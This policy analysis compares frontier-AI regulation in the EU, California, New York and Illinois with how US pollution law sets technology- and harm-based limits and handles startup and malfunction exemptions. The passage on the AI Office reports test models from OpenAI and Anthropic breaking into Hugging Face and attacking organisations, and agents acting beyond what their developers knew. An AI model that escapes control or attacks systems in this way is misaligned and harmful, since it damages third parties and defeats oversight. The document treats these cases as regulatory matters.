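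Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the regulator is enforcing definitions over which it has little power. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task if it had not refused. This is cautious, because it can only raise the measured capability. But another company could count refusals as failures, and its model would then stay below the same tier for longer. Martino Lena wants a public list of the points at which companies make such choices, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them. She thinks having the regulator set the choices itself would be too optimistic, given how fast the technology is changing.

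The Code requires signatories to assess risk "continuously", but in practice this mostly means at checkpoints. The company runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a date, a stage of training or an increase in the number of users. It also monitors the model after release. It must do a full assessment before release, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the model's risks are acceptable has been materially undermined. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that weakens this case, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

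For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the regulator an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range within a month. So the company may skip scheduled updates for an unchanged model while attackers get better at defeating its filters, and it has to act only when it has grounds to think they are succeeding.

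Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models poorly has a later deadline.

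### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. From that date, it can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

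The European Commission used the powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information in late August. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

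Over the summer, two OpenAI models under test produced more than 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious problem because the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company becomes aware of it.

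By early December the AI Office had not fined anyone under these rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The same people said that the Act has exemptions for research, but that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Unlike an inspector of mine water, the Commission has no numerical limit to enforce, so it would have to show that a company's assessment or safeguards were inadequate for a risk whose acceptable level the company had defined.

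Virkkunen seems to favour a simpler approach. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that a company that describes its system as very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act does not define a level of danger at which a system would automatically be kept off the market.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

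The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. These figures determine which risks a developer writes about. A risk threshold would also need a likelihood, and the law doesn't specify whether a developer may run a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an incident.

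Under SB 53, developers must review their framework at least once a year and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They may send it on another reasonable schedule if they notify the office in writing.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have to report a break-in that injures nobody to the EU within five days, but not to California.

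The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish, fails to report, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. A mine that exceeded one daily limit for 15 days could face slightly more. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million.

New York nearly set a limit too. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a vague compliance limit, but a court could have applied it regardless of what the company's framework permitted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amendments removed the prohibition, among other things. The law takes effect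 on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law very similar in scope and substance to the other two, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The exception is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

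The Illinois auditors are an important addition, because California mostly has to rely on what developers and whistleblowers report. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company whose framework permits a dangerous model can therefore release that model and pass its audit.

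Enforcing a company's own promises may also discourage precise ones. A developer that takes seven months to retest its models breaks the law if it promised to retest every six months, but almost certainly doesn't if it promised to retest "as appropriate". SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax a threshold shortly before a model crossed it, and the public might not learn of the change for up to a month. The duty to comply applies to the framework that a company publishes to satisfy SB 53, so the state can't necessarily enforce a more ambitious promise in Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy.

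Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach as a response to uncertainty. AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the results, and it gives the state the means to check them. This is meant to produce evidence for better rules. They don't regard the law as the final stage, and they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and obtain better information on incidents. Their argument is a good one against writing a permanent number into law in 2025, but it is weaker against requiring each company to publish its own number, since that would produce the kind of evidence SB 53 is meant to generate.

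Congress has not enacted a comparable federal law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than the state laws by forbidding developers to deploy an advanced system unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill still contains no numerical safety limit. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Other proposals would override some state AI laws.

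The table sets out the laws as they stood in early December 2026. The penalties are maximums.

| Law | Who sets the threshold | When it applies | Risks covered | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, unless a technical standard does | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products; tests before sale, then monitoring throughout use | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The provider and national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
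| EU AI Act, ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | The legislature, as "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | Since 2 December 2026 | Production of this material | The AI Office or national authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, largest general-purpose models | The provider, which must justify it to the AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026; before release, at trigger points, and usually every six months | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation and other systemic risks | The provider, outside evaluators and the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
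| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer, in its published framework | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027; Illinois in stages from January 2027 | Catastrophic risks from weapons, autonomous attacks or crimes, and loss of control | State authorities, plus a yearly independent auditor in Illinois from 2028 | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million |

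## How the value of a limit is chosen

A legislature that wanted to put a safety figure into one of these AI laws could choose it the way pollution law does, with either a technology-based limit or a harm-based limit. The Clean Water Act uses both. According to EPA's permit manual, the national limits for each industry don't depend on the condition of the river that receives the wastewater, and a permit writer must add stricter limits if the national ones don't protect the river enough.

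### From a treatment plant to a number

EPA begins by choosing a model technology for the industry from several treatment systems, after estimating what each would cost and how much pollution it would remove. The law determines how much the cost matters. For the "best practicable" technology, which existing plants had to match by 1977, EPA weighs the cost to industry against the benefit of cleaner water. For the "best available" technology, which applies to toxic pollutants among others and had a final deadline in 1989, the industry must be able to afford the system, but EPA doesn't have to show that the benefit is worth the cost. Plants can use any method that meets the resulting number, not just the model technology.

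EPA then collects data from plants that run the technology well. EPA's *Technical Development Document for the Final Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* describes the work behind the 2004 rules for meat and poultry plants. One parameter was biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that bacteria consume as they break down waste in the water. Nine poultry plants had the chosen type of treatment and a usable average for it. Their averages ran from 1.77 to 19.40 milligrams per litre, with a median of 7.0. The plant at the median had supplied only monthly summaries, so EPA used a plant with a similar long-term average, 7.98, that had supplied individual readings.

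"Best technology" is less demanding than it sounds, because the limit came from a middling plant among those that had the technology. The monthly limit was 16, about nine times the cleanest plant's average, though the dirtiest plant would still have had to improve.

EPA also discards readings that don't represent normal, competent operation. In the poultry data it dropped seven months when one plant was starting up its treatment system, a week when another had an upset, and a nitrogen reading of 2,934 mg/l that was probably a typing error. This is reasonable if the limit is supposed to describe a well-run plant. But the "99th percentile" then covers only readings from normal operation, so a plant's full record would contain more high readings than the calculation implies.

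Even a well-run plant has better and worse days, so EPA fits a curve to the readings. It uses a variant of the lognormal distribution, which has no values below zero and a long tail of high ones. From the curve it calculates two variability factors and multiplies the long-term average by each. The daily factor gives the 99th percentile of daily readings, and the monthly factor gives the 95th percentile of monthly averages. For the poultry plants, EPA rounded the results up to whole numbers:

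| Parameter | Long-term average | Daily factor | Daily maximum | Monthly factor | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemical oxygen demand | 7.98 mg/l | 3.25 | 26 mg/l | 1.96 | 16 mg/l |
| Total suspended solids | 10.2 mg/l | 2.94 | 30 mg/l | 1.87 | 20 mg/l |

An invented plant shows where such factors come from. Suppose it averages 10 mg/l, and its daily readings are lognormal with a coefficient of variation of 0.6, meaning that their standard deviation is 0.6 times the average, or 6 mg/l. The standard deviation of the logarithms of the readings, σ, follows from this:

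σ² = ln(1 + 0.6²) = 0.3075, so σ = 0.5545

The 99th percentile of a normal curve lies 2.326 standard deviations above its middle, so:

daily maximum = 10 × e<sup>(2.326 × 0.5545 − 0.3075/2)</sup> = 31.1 mg/l

Subtracting half of σ² corrects for the fact that a lognormal distribution's average is higher than its median. If the plant takes four independent samples a month, highs and lows partly cancel out, and the variance of the monthly average is a quarter of the daily variance. The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle:

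σ<sub>4</sub>² = ln(1 + 0.6²/4) = 0.0862, so σ<sub>4</sub> = 0.2936

monthly average limit = 10 × e<sup>(1.645 × 0.2936 − 0.0862/2)</sup> = 15.5 mg/l

With 30 independent samples a month, the same method would give only 11.9 mg/l, so a monthly limit depends on how often the plant is expected to sample. Monthly averages also vary more when the samples are not independent and one bad day tends to follow another, and EPA raised several of the poultry limits to allow for this.

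### Why a 99th-percentile limit has no 1% allowance

Companies have often objected that even a good plant will sometimes violate such a limit. They argue that if EPA sets the daily maximum at a level that a good plant exceeds one day in 100, it should treat a plant that exceeds it that often as compliant. They make the same argument about the monthly limit, which a good plant exceeds one month in 20.

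EPA replies that it uses the percentiles to set the limit, not to predict how often a plant will exceed it. It has to choose a percentile below the 100th, because the 100th percentile of a lognormal curve is infinite. In its view, a plant that aims for the long-term average and keeps its equipment under control can comply at all times. Two federal appeals courts have accepted this. In 1989 the Fifth Circuit found it reasonable to conclude that readings above the percentiles come either from poor quality control, which the plant can fix, or from upsets, for which it has a legal defence. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit upheld monthly limits for paper mills and held that EPA had never intended the "rigid probabilistic interpretation" that the industry gave them.

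This resolves the legal question better than the statistical one. If the invented plant's readings follow its curve, 1% of them exceed the daily limit of 31.1 mg/l, whatever the cause. With independent readings every day, the plant would exceed the limit three or four times a year on average, and would have about a one in 40 chance of going a year without exceeding it.

EPA's position works only if the plant changes the curve. The plant could cut exceedances to about one day in 1,000 by lowering its average from 10 to 6.5 mg/l. It could achieve roughly the same by keeping its average at 10 and reducing the coefficient of variation from 0.6 to 0.4, for example through better maintenance or a back-up system. A strict rule gives the plant a reason to make these changes, which a 1% allowance would remove. But a plant that treated the limit as its target and averaged 31.1 mg/l would exceed it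 on 39% of days. The monthly limit helps to prevent this, and EPA chose a lower percentile for it to push plants towards the long-term average.

### The best 12 percent

For poultry plants, EPA had a lot of freedom in deciding which performance to base the limit on. The Clean Air Act gives it less. For existing waste incinerators, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of units. For new ones, it must at least match the best similar unit. EPA must impose this minimum, called the floor, whatever the cost. It may set a stricter limit after considering cost, energy use and other effects.

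*Medical Waste Institute and Energy Recovery Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Sentelle, 2011), a federal appeals court opinion, recounts how EPA set emission floors for medical waste incinerators. EPA issued its first standards in 1997, covering nine pollutants and three sizes of incinerator, with a floor for each combination, or 27 in total. It lacked enough emissions data, so it used the limits in state rules and permits instead. For 17 of the 27 floors, these limits covered less than 12 percent of the incinerators, and EPA filled the gap with figures from incinerators that had no pollution controls. In 1999 the court called the method "hopelessly irrational" and told EPA to explain it, but left the standards in force.

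By September 2002, when the industry had to comply fully, about 94% of the incinerators had shut down or were about to, and another 3% obtained exemptions. When EPA recalculated the floors, it could get reliable data only from the 57 units still running. It based its 2009 limits on the best of these units, and most of the limits became stricter.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 incinerators emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of a pollutant. The best 12 average 6.5, so that is the floor. If the 94 incinerators above that level close, six remain, and 12% of six is less than one. A new floor based on the single best would be 1. The limit would fall by 85% although no incinerator had become cleaner, and five of the six that passed the first time would fail.

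The industry called this "MACT-on-MACT", after the maximum achievable control technology that the standards are meant to reflect. It argued that Congress had authorised only one floor, and that EPA had to consider costs before tightening the limits again. The court disagreed. Sentelle explains that EPA had concluded its original data were unreliable, so it was in effect setting the floor for the first time. The decision therefore doesn't establish that EPA may reset a valid floor every few years without considering costs.

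A hospital can send its waste elsewhere or sterilise much of it with steam, so closing an incinerator may have been a cheap way to cut pollution. The closures therefore don't prove that the standard failed. But a floor based on the best performers is set without regard to whether the others have such an alternative.

### Working back from harm

A harm-based limit is calculated from the level of harm that can be tolerated, not from what treatment can achieve. Suppose a river carries 90 litres of water a second with 1 mg/l of a metal, fish can tolerate 2 mg/l, and a factory adds 10 litres of wastewater a second. The combined flow of 100 litres a second can carry 200 mg of metal a second. The river already carries 90 mg, which leaves 110 mg for the factory's 10 litres, so its limit is 11 mg/l. If the best treatment achieves only 15 mg/l, the factory must still meet 11 mg/l or stop discharging.

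Safety regulators do the same with probabilities. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these levels, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Cost and available technology therefore affect how far the operator must reduce a risk in the middle band, but they can't justify a risk above the upper limit.

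Choosing an acceptable level of risk requires judgements that no calculation can supply. Koessler and colleagues identify three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make these judgements. A level fixed in advance is harder to relax later, but it gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. This is a serious weakness for AI, where risk estimates are so uncertain.

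Anterola and colleagues made such a calculation for cyberattacks, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the example. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide the total among ten types of attack. For ransomware and similar intrusions at large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

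They then assume that public access to Mythos Preview would add 10% to the number of attempts, or 5,000 a year. They also assume that 60% of these would succeed, because the model completed six of its ten attempts on a simulated company network. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten types of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion.

The paper uses the $1 billion of damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk as the acceptable level. This is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so the developer would have to reduce dangerous access to the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The table shows the paper's estimates of the added harm per year for different kinds of access and totals for cybercrime.

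| Who can use the model | Cybercrime at $100 billion | At $500 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by free download | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
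| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

If these figures were right, a $1 billion limit would rule out public access even with filters. But the calculation is a poor basis for a limit on advanced hacking ability, because 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, scams and other low-skill crime. Only the remaining 27% depends on the simulated attack, the test meant to show the danger. By the same method, a model that never completed that attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, so the limit would also forbid the public release of much weaker models.

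The estimate for large-company intrusions also depends heavily on the method. It counts only the 5,000 additional attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. That would reduce the estimate from $12 billion to $1.7 billion.

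They acknowledge most of these problems and make only one firm claim, that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of totals for cybercrime. But they assume the same growth in the number of attacks throughout that range, and that growth is a guess. The benchmark doesn't quite fit either, because California applies the $1 billion to a single incident and they apply it to a year of mostly small ones.

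They set their proposed trigger at an observed jump in capability instead of deriving it from the dollar figures. The harm calculation only gives a reason to care about the trigger. A model would reach it by completing the 32-step network attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, one success in any number of attempts is enough. They picked this point because no model before 2026 had reached it.

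For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for the weakest threshold that the leading companies already accept, without estimating harm. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress, which adds 12 months of extra progress over a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold pace, which adds the same amount in three months. They propose the fivefold pace, sustained for at least three months, because reaching it takes a more capable model. On their measure, Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the earlier trend. Unlike the Clean Air Act's floor, which is based on the best performers, this limit is based on the least demanding promise, so it would require little that companies haven't already agreed to.

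### Rules that state only the result

A harm-based standard usually has to become a number or an instruction that one polluter can follow. In the river example, the calculation gives the factory a limit of 11 mg/l. A regulator could skip the calculation and forbid the factory to contribute to a level above 2 mg/l in the river.

San Francisco's wastewater permit contained conditions of this type. The city had repeatedly spilled raw sewage during big storms, according to KQED, and might have to spend billions on its sewers. It challenged the conditions, and in March 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in its favor. The Court held that the Clean Water Act does not authorize EPA to impose conditions that make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into, according to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

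The ruling allows limits that aren't numbers. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the court rejected the city's broader argument that every limitation must be an effluent limitation, meaning a restriction on the discharge itself. The opinion, as KQED quotes it, also accepts "narrative limitations", which are instructions in words. EPA can still tell a city how to run its sewers, but it has to work out what the city must do. The four dissenting justices thought the statute's phrase "any more stringent limitation" was broad enough to cover the disputed conditions.

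End-result rules are attractive to a regulator that knows less than the company it regulates, because they cover causes of harm that nobody foresaw. But the result may depend on other people. A factory could break an end-result rule on the level of metal in a river without changing anything it does, if a second factory opened upstream and raised that level.

The decision interprets one statute and doesn't bind anyone who writes AI law. But the ban on models that create an "unreasonable risk", which New York removed from its RAISE Act, also stated only a result. And several AI developers can contribute to the same harm, as factories can pollute the same river. For example, an attacker can use one company's model to find a target and another's to write the code. A limit of $1 billion in added harm could mean $1 billion for each company or for all of them together. With five companies, the first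 reading would permit $5 billion in total. The second would require someone to divide the $1 billion among the companies, as a permit writer divides a river's pollution limit among factories.

### What a technology-based AI limit would look like

A regulator could apply EPA's method to the rate at which a deployed system complies with dangerous requests. It would fix the test requests, the methods of attack and the way of judging answers, then choose a model technology, such as a model trained to refuse, with automatic filters and human review of suspicious accounts. It would collect daily results from developers that ran such a system well, leaving out days when a filter was broken. If those systems complied with an average of 4 per 1,000 dangerous requests, with the same coefficient of variation as the invented plant, the daily maximum would be 12.5 per 1,000. With four tests a month, the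 monthly limit would be 6.2 per 1,000. Developers could choose how to meet these limits, and the numbers would settle any dispute over what "significantly" means.

The small number of developers would be a problem. About a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and 12 percent of 12 is 1.4, so one company's results could set the limit for everyone. The Clean Air Act has a better rule for small categories of industrial sources of toxic air pollutants. It bases the limit on the best five sources when a category has fewer than 30. Even then, each of the five developers would know that its results helped set the limit. A developer might hold back a better filter to avoid a stricter rule, or a leading one might welcome a limit its rivals couldn't meet.

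The regulator would also have to prevent dilution. EPA generally prefers to limit the weight of a pollutant per unit of production, because a plant can meet a limit on concentration by adding clean water. If a limit applied to the share of conversations that end in dangerous help, a developer could meet it by attracting more harmless users. Using a fixed set of test requests would avoid this, as would capping the total number of dangerous answers.

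Existing AI safeguards might all be weak. When performance is inadequate across an entire industry, EPA can base the best available technology on equipment used in another industry. An AI regulator might similarly look at how banks check customers' identities before giving them access to risky services.

An AI limit would also go out of date quickly. Four failures per 1,000 might be harmless from a model that knows little chemistry but not from its successor. EPA's limit stays in force until the agency revises it, which took 12 years for medical waste incinerators.

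Lawmakers have tried to solve this problem with the phrase "state of the art", which lets the standard move without a new rule. The EU's AI Act requires the largest models to undergo evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the new EU ban on AI-generated sexual images applies a similar test to safeguards. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished the phrase from the "generally recognised rules of technology", which require only what most practitioners already do. "State of the art" moves the standard to the front of technical development, so a regulator needn't wait for a better method to become common. For nuclear plants, German law goes further and applies the "state of science and technology", which is close to a harm-based limit. The operator must take whatever precautions current science considers necessary, and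 if they are not yet technically possible, the plant gets no licence.

For AI, the "generally recognised rules" would let a developer use the same filters as everyone else, while "state of the art" would require the best filters that work in practice. The nuclear standard would prohibit release if even those were inadequate. "State of the art" gives a developer no number to compare its test results with. The EU reduces this problem for large factories by publishing the emission ranges that the best available techniques achieve, and authorities then have four years to bring existing permits into line. Four years would be far too long for AI, but a similar document with a shorter deadline would give developers a number without fixing it in law.

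### The case for and against

Ackerman and Stewart (1985), in *Reforming Environmental Law*, made a well-known case against technology-based limits. They argued that uniform rules waste billions of dollars by requiring much the same thing of plants whose costs and local pollution problems are very different. The rules are usually strictest for new plants, which encourages companies to keep old ones running. A company gains nothing by doing better than the limit, so it has little reason to invent better equipment. Ackerman and Stewart wanted the government to decide how much total pollution to allow and then let companies trade permits. They thought this would also make public debate more honest, because debates about technology hide the question of how much pollution is acceptable.

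In *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, Latin (1985) objected that such critics compared real uniform standards with an ideal version of the alternative. Tailoring limits to local harm takes knowledge that regulators rarely have, and each estimate gives a company something to dispute. Uniform standards are crude, but an agency can write them with less information, defend them in court and enforce them consistently. Wagner (2000) went further, arguing in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* that these standards had succeeded where limits based on the science of harm had stalled.

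The Clean Air Act's history supports Latin and Wagner. From 1970 the Act required EPA to set harm-based limits for hazardous air pollutants, with an ample margin of safety. In 20 years EPA regulated only seven, partly because it could rarely show what level was safe. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and switched to technology-based limits, including the floor based on the best 12 percent, and required a later review of the remaining risk.

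Their argument about information is even stronger for AI. Fish toxicity is much better understood than a chatbot's effect on crime, and Anterola and colleagues' estimates for a single type of attack can differ almost twentyfold depending on the method. A limit on failures per 1,000 test requests doesn't require such an estimate. It suits harms frequent enough to measure, such as leaks of personal data or compliance with dangerous requests.

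Some of Ackerman and Stewart's objections also apply to AI. A limit that applied only to new models would encourage developers to keep older, less safe ones in service. Trading looks less promising, because a company that bought permission to be careless about biological weapons would put everyone at risk, however careful the seller was. Their point about goals is the most important. A model with the best available filters might block 99% of dangerous requests and still be too dangerous to release, and testing it against a technology-based limit would not show this.

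When a technology-based limit and a harm-based limit differ, the Clean Water Act applies the stricter one. An AI regulator could do the same, with a technology-based limit on how often safeguards fail and a harm-based limit on who may use the model. A developer with the best filters in the industry might then pass every daily test and still have to restrict its model to vetted users.

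## What "at all times" means in pollution law

A limit on how often a safeguard fails has to account for the hours when the safeguard isn't working at all. US air pollution law has faced the same problem since the 1970s. The Clean Air Act defines an emission limitation or standard as a requirement that limits emissions "on a continuous basis", but it doesn't define "continuous". Power plants and factories often release far more pollution than usual while they start up, shut down or malfunction, because they run less efficiently and may bypass their pollution controls. Since 2008, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit has decided four major cases on how far regulators may excuse this extra pollution.

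### The exemption that failed in 2008

In 1994 EPA exempted plants from its numerical limits on hazardous air pollutants during startups, shutdowns and malfunctions. A plant still had a "general duty" to minimise emissions and had to follow a written plan for doing so that was part of its permit. Over the next twelve years EPA took the plan out of the permit, made it harder for the public to see, and finally dropped the requirement to follow it, leaving only the general duty.

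The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that a standard with an automatic exemption for every startup was not continuous. EPA replied that the standard was continuous because the general duty applied whenever the numerical limit did not.

Rogers (2008), writing for the majority in *Sierra Club v. EPA*, agreed with EPA that a continuous standard need not be an unchanging one, and that Congress had mainly wanted to stop companies from using their controls only some of the time. But the court struck down the exemption because whatever applied during a startup had to meet the Act's requirements for hazardous pollutants, and EPA conceded that the general duty did not. The Act lets EPA replace a numerical limit with rules about equipment or working practices only where a numerical limit isn't feasible, and EPA had not claimed that one was infeasible.

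Judge Randolph dissented, mainly because the Sierra Club had missed the 60-day deadline for challenging the 1994 rule by many years. He also pointed out that the word "continuous" mattered little to the majority's reasoning. In his view, the majority really objected to the general duty because it was the wrong kind of standard, not because it left a gap in time. He seems to be right, and that makes the decision more demanding, because a regulator can't make an interrupted limit continuous by telling companies to be careful during the interruptions.

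### Who decides whether a violator pays

EPA next tried an affirmative defence. In its 2010 rule for cement plants, it replaced the exemption for malfunctions with a defence against financial penalties in private lawsuits. If a plant that exceeded a limit proved that the malfunction was unavoidable and that the plant had met the other conditions, the judge could not impose a penalty.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group, objected that this decision belonged to the courts. EPA answered that the Act allows only "appropriate" penalties, and that it was merely explaining which penalties were appropriate. EPA also argued that it needed the defence to reconcile limits that apply continuously with equipment that sometimes fails, however well a company runs it.

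Kavanaugh (2014) sided with the environmental groups in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Congress had told judges to consider factors such as a company's good faith, its compliance history, the length and seriousness of the violation, and how much the company gained from it. EPA's point about failing equipment was a good argument for a judge in a particular case, but it didn't give EPA the power to decide every case in advance.

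A cement plant with an unavoidable breakdown can therefore still ask for a penalty of zero. But the judge may also consider how much harm the breakdown did. Under EPA's rule, that harm would have been irrelevant once the plant had proved its defence. EPA has since been removing similar defences from its other emission rules, including one for makers of polyether polyols in 2025.

### State plans

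States write their own plans for meeting national air quality standards, subject to EPA's approval. Many of the plans EPA approved in a hurry in the 1970s excused excess emissions. West Virginia's limits on visible smoke, for example, applied "at all times except in periods of start-ups, shutdowns and malfunctions". In 2015 EPA ordered 35 states and the District of Columbia to revise their plans, reasoning that a limit with such an exception isn't continuous.

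About half of those states and a group of companies challenged the order. They argued that a limit could be continuous without applying in every period, because Congress meant only to ban controls that companies adjusted to the day's air quality. They also argued that general duties in the plans filled any gaps.

The D.C. Circuit's *Environ Comm FL Elec Power v. EPA* (2024), usually called *Florida Electric*, overturned EPA's order on exemptions without deciding either point. The majority relied on a difference in the Act's wording. For hazardous pollutants, the Act requires EPA to set emission standards, but for state plans it requires emission limitations and other measures "as may be necessary or appropriate" to meet the Act's requirements. A state might meet the national air quality standards with measures that aren't continuous, so EPA could insist on continuity only if it first found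 continuity necessary or appropriate, which it had not done. The court applied the same reasoning to provisions that let a state official grant exemptions case by case.

Judge Pillard disagreed with this part of the decision. She noted that the states themselves called their rules emission limitations, and she thought the ordinary meaning of "continuous" was "uninterrupted". She also gave examples of what the exceptions could hide, including a facility in Georgia that exceeded its limits thousands of times in four years and another plant that released three times its daily limit of a pollutant in nine hours. In her view, companies could often prevent such releases but had little reason to pay for the equipment while the releases were exempt.

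Her best argument is that states estimate total pollution by assuming plants comply all year, and often nobody tracks exempt emissions carefully. A state with broad exemptions may therefore believe it meets the air quality standards because it hasn't counted the pollution that would show otherwise. The majority replied that EPA had chosen not to rely on this argument. That was enough to overturn the order, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem.

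EPA won on two other types of provision. The court agreed that Tennessee had to fix its plan, which could be read as letting state officials block lawsuits by EPA or private citizens. For the reason it had given in the cement case, the court also ruled that states can't write defences that bar a remedy, such as a fine, for something that still counts as a violation.

### A defence that leaves the limit in force

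The fourth case concerned the operating permits that Title V of the Act requires for large sources of air pollution. From 1992, EPA's permit rules contained a complete defence for emergencies, so a plant that proved its case was not liable at all. EPA withdrew the defence in 2023 because it thought the defence took power away from the courts and, by working as an exemption, stopped the limits from applying continuously. The SSM Litigation Group, a coalition of trade associations, sued.

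By the time of the decision, EPA had conceded that *Florida Electric* ruled out its first reason. A complete defence determines whether a company is liable, so it doesn't restrict a judge's choice of penalty for a liable company.

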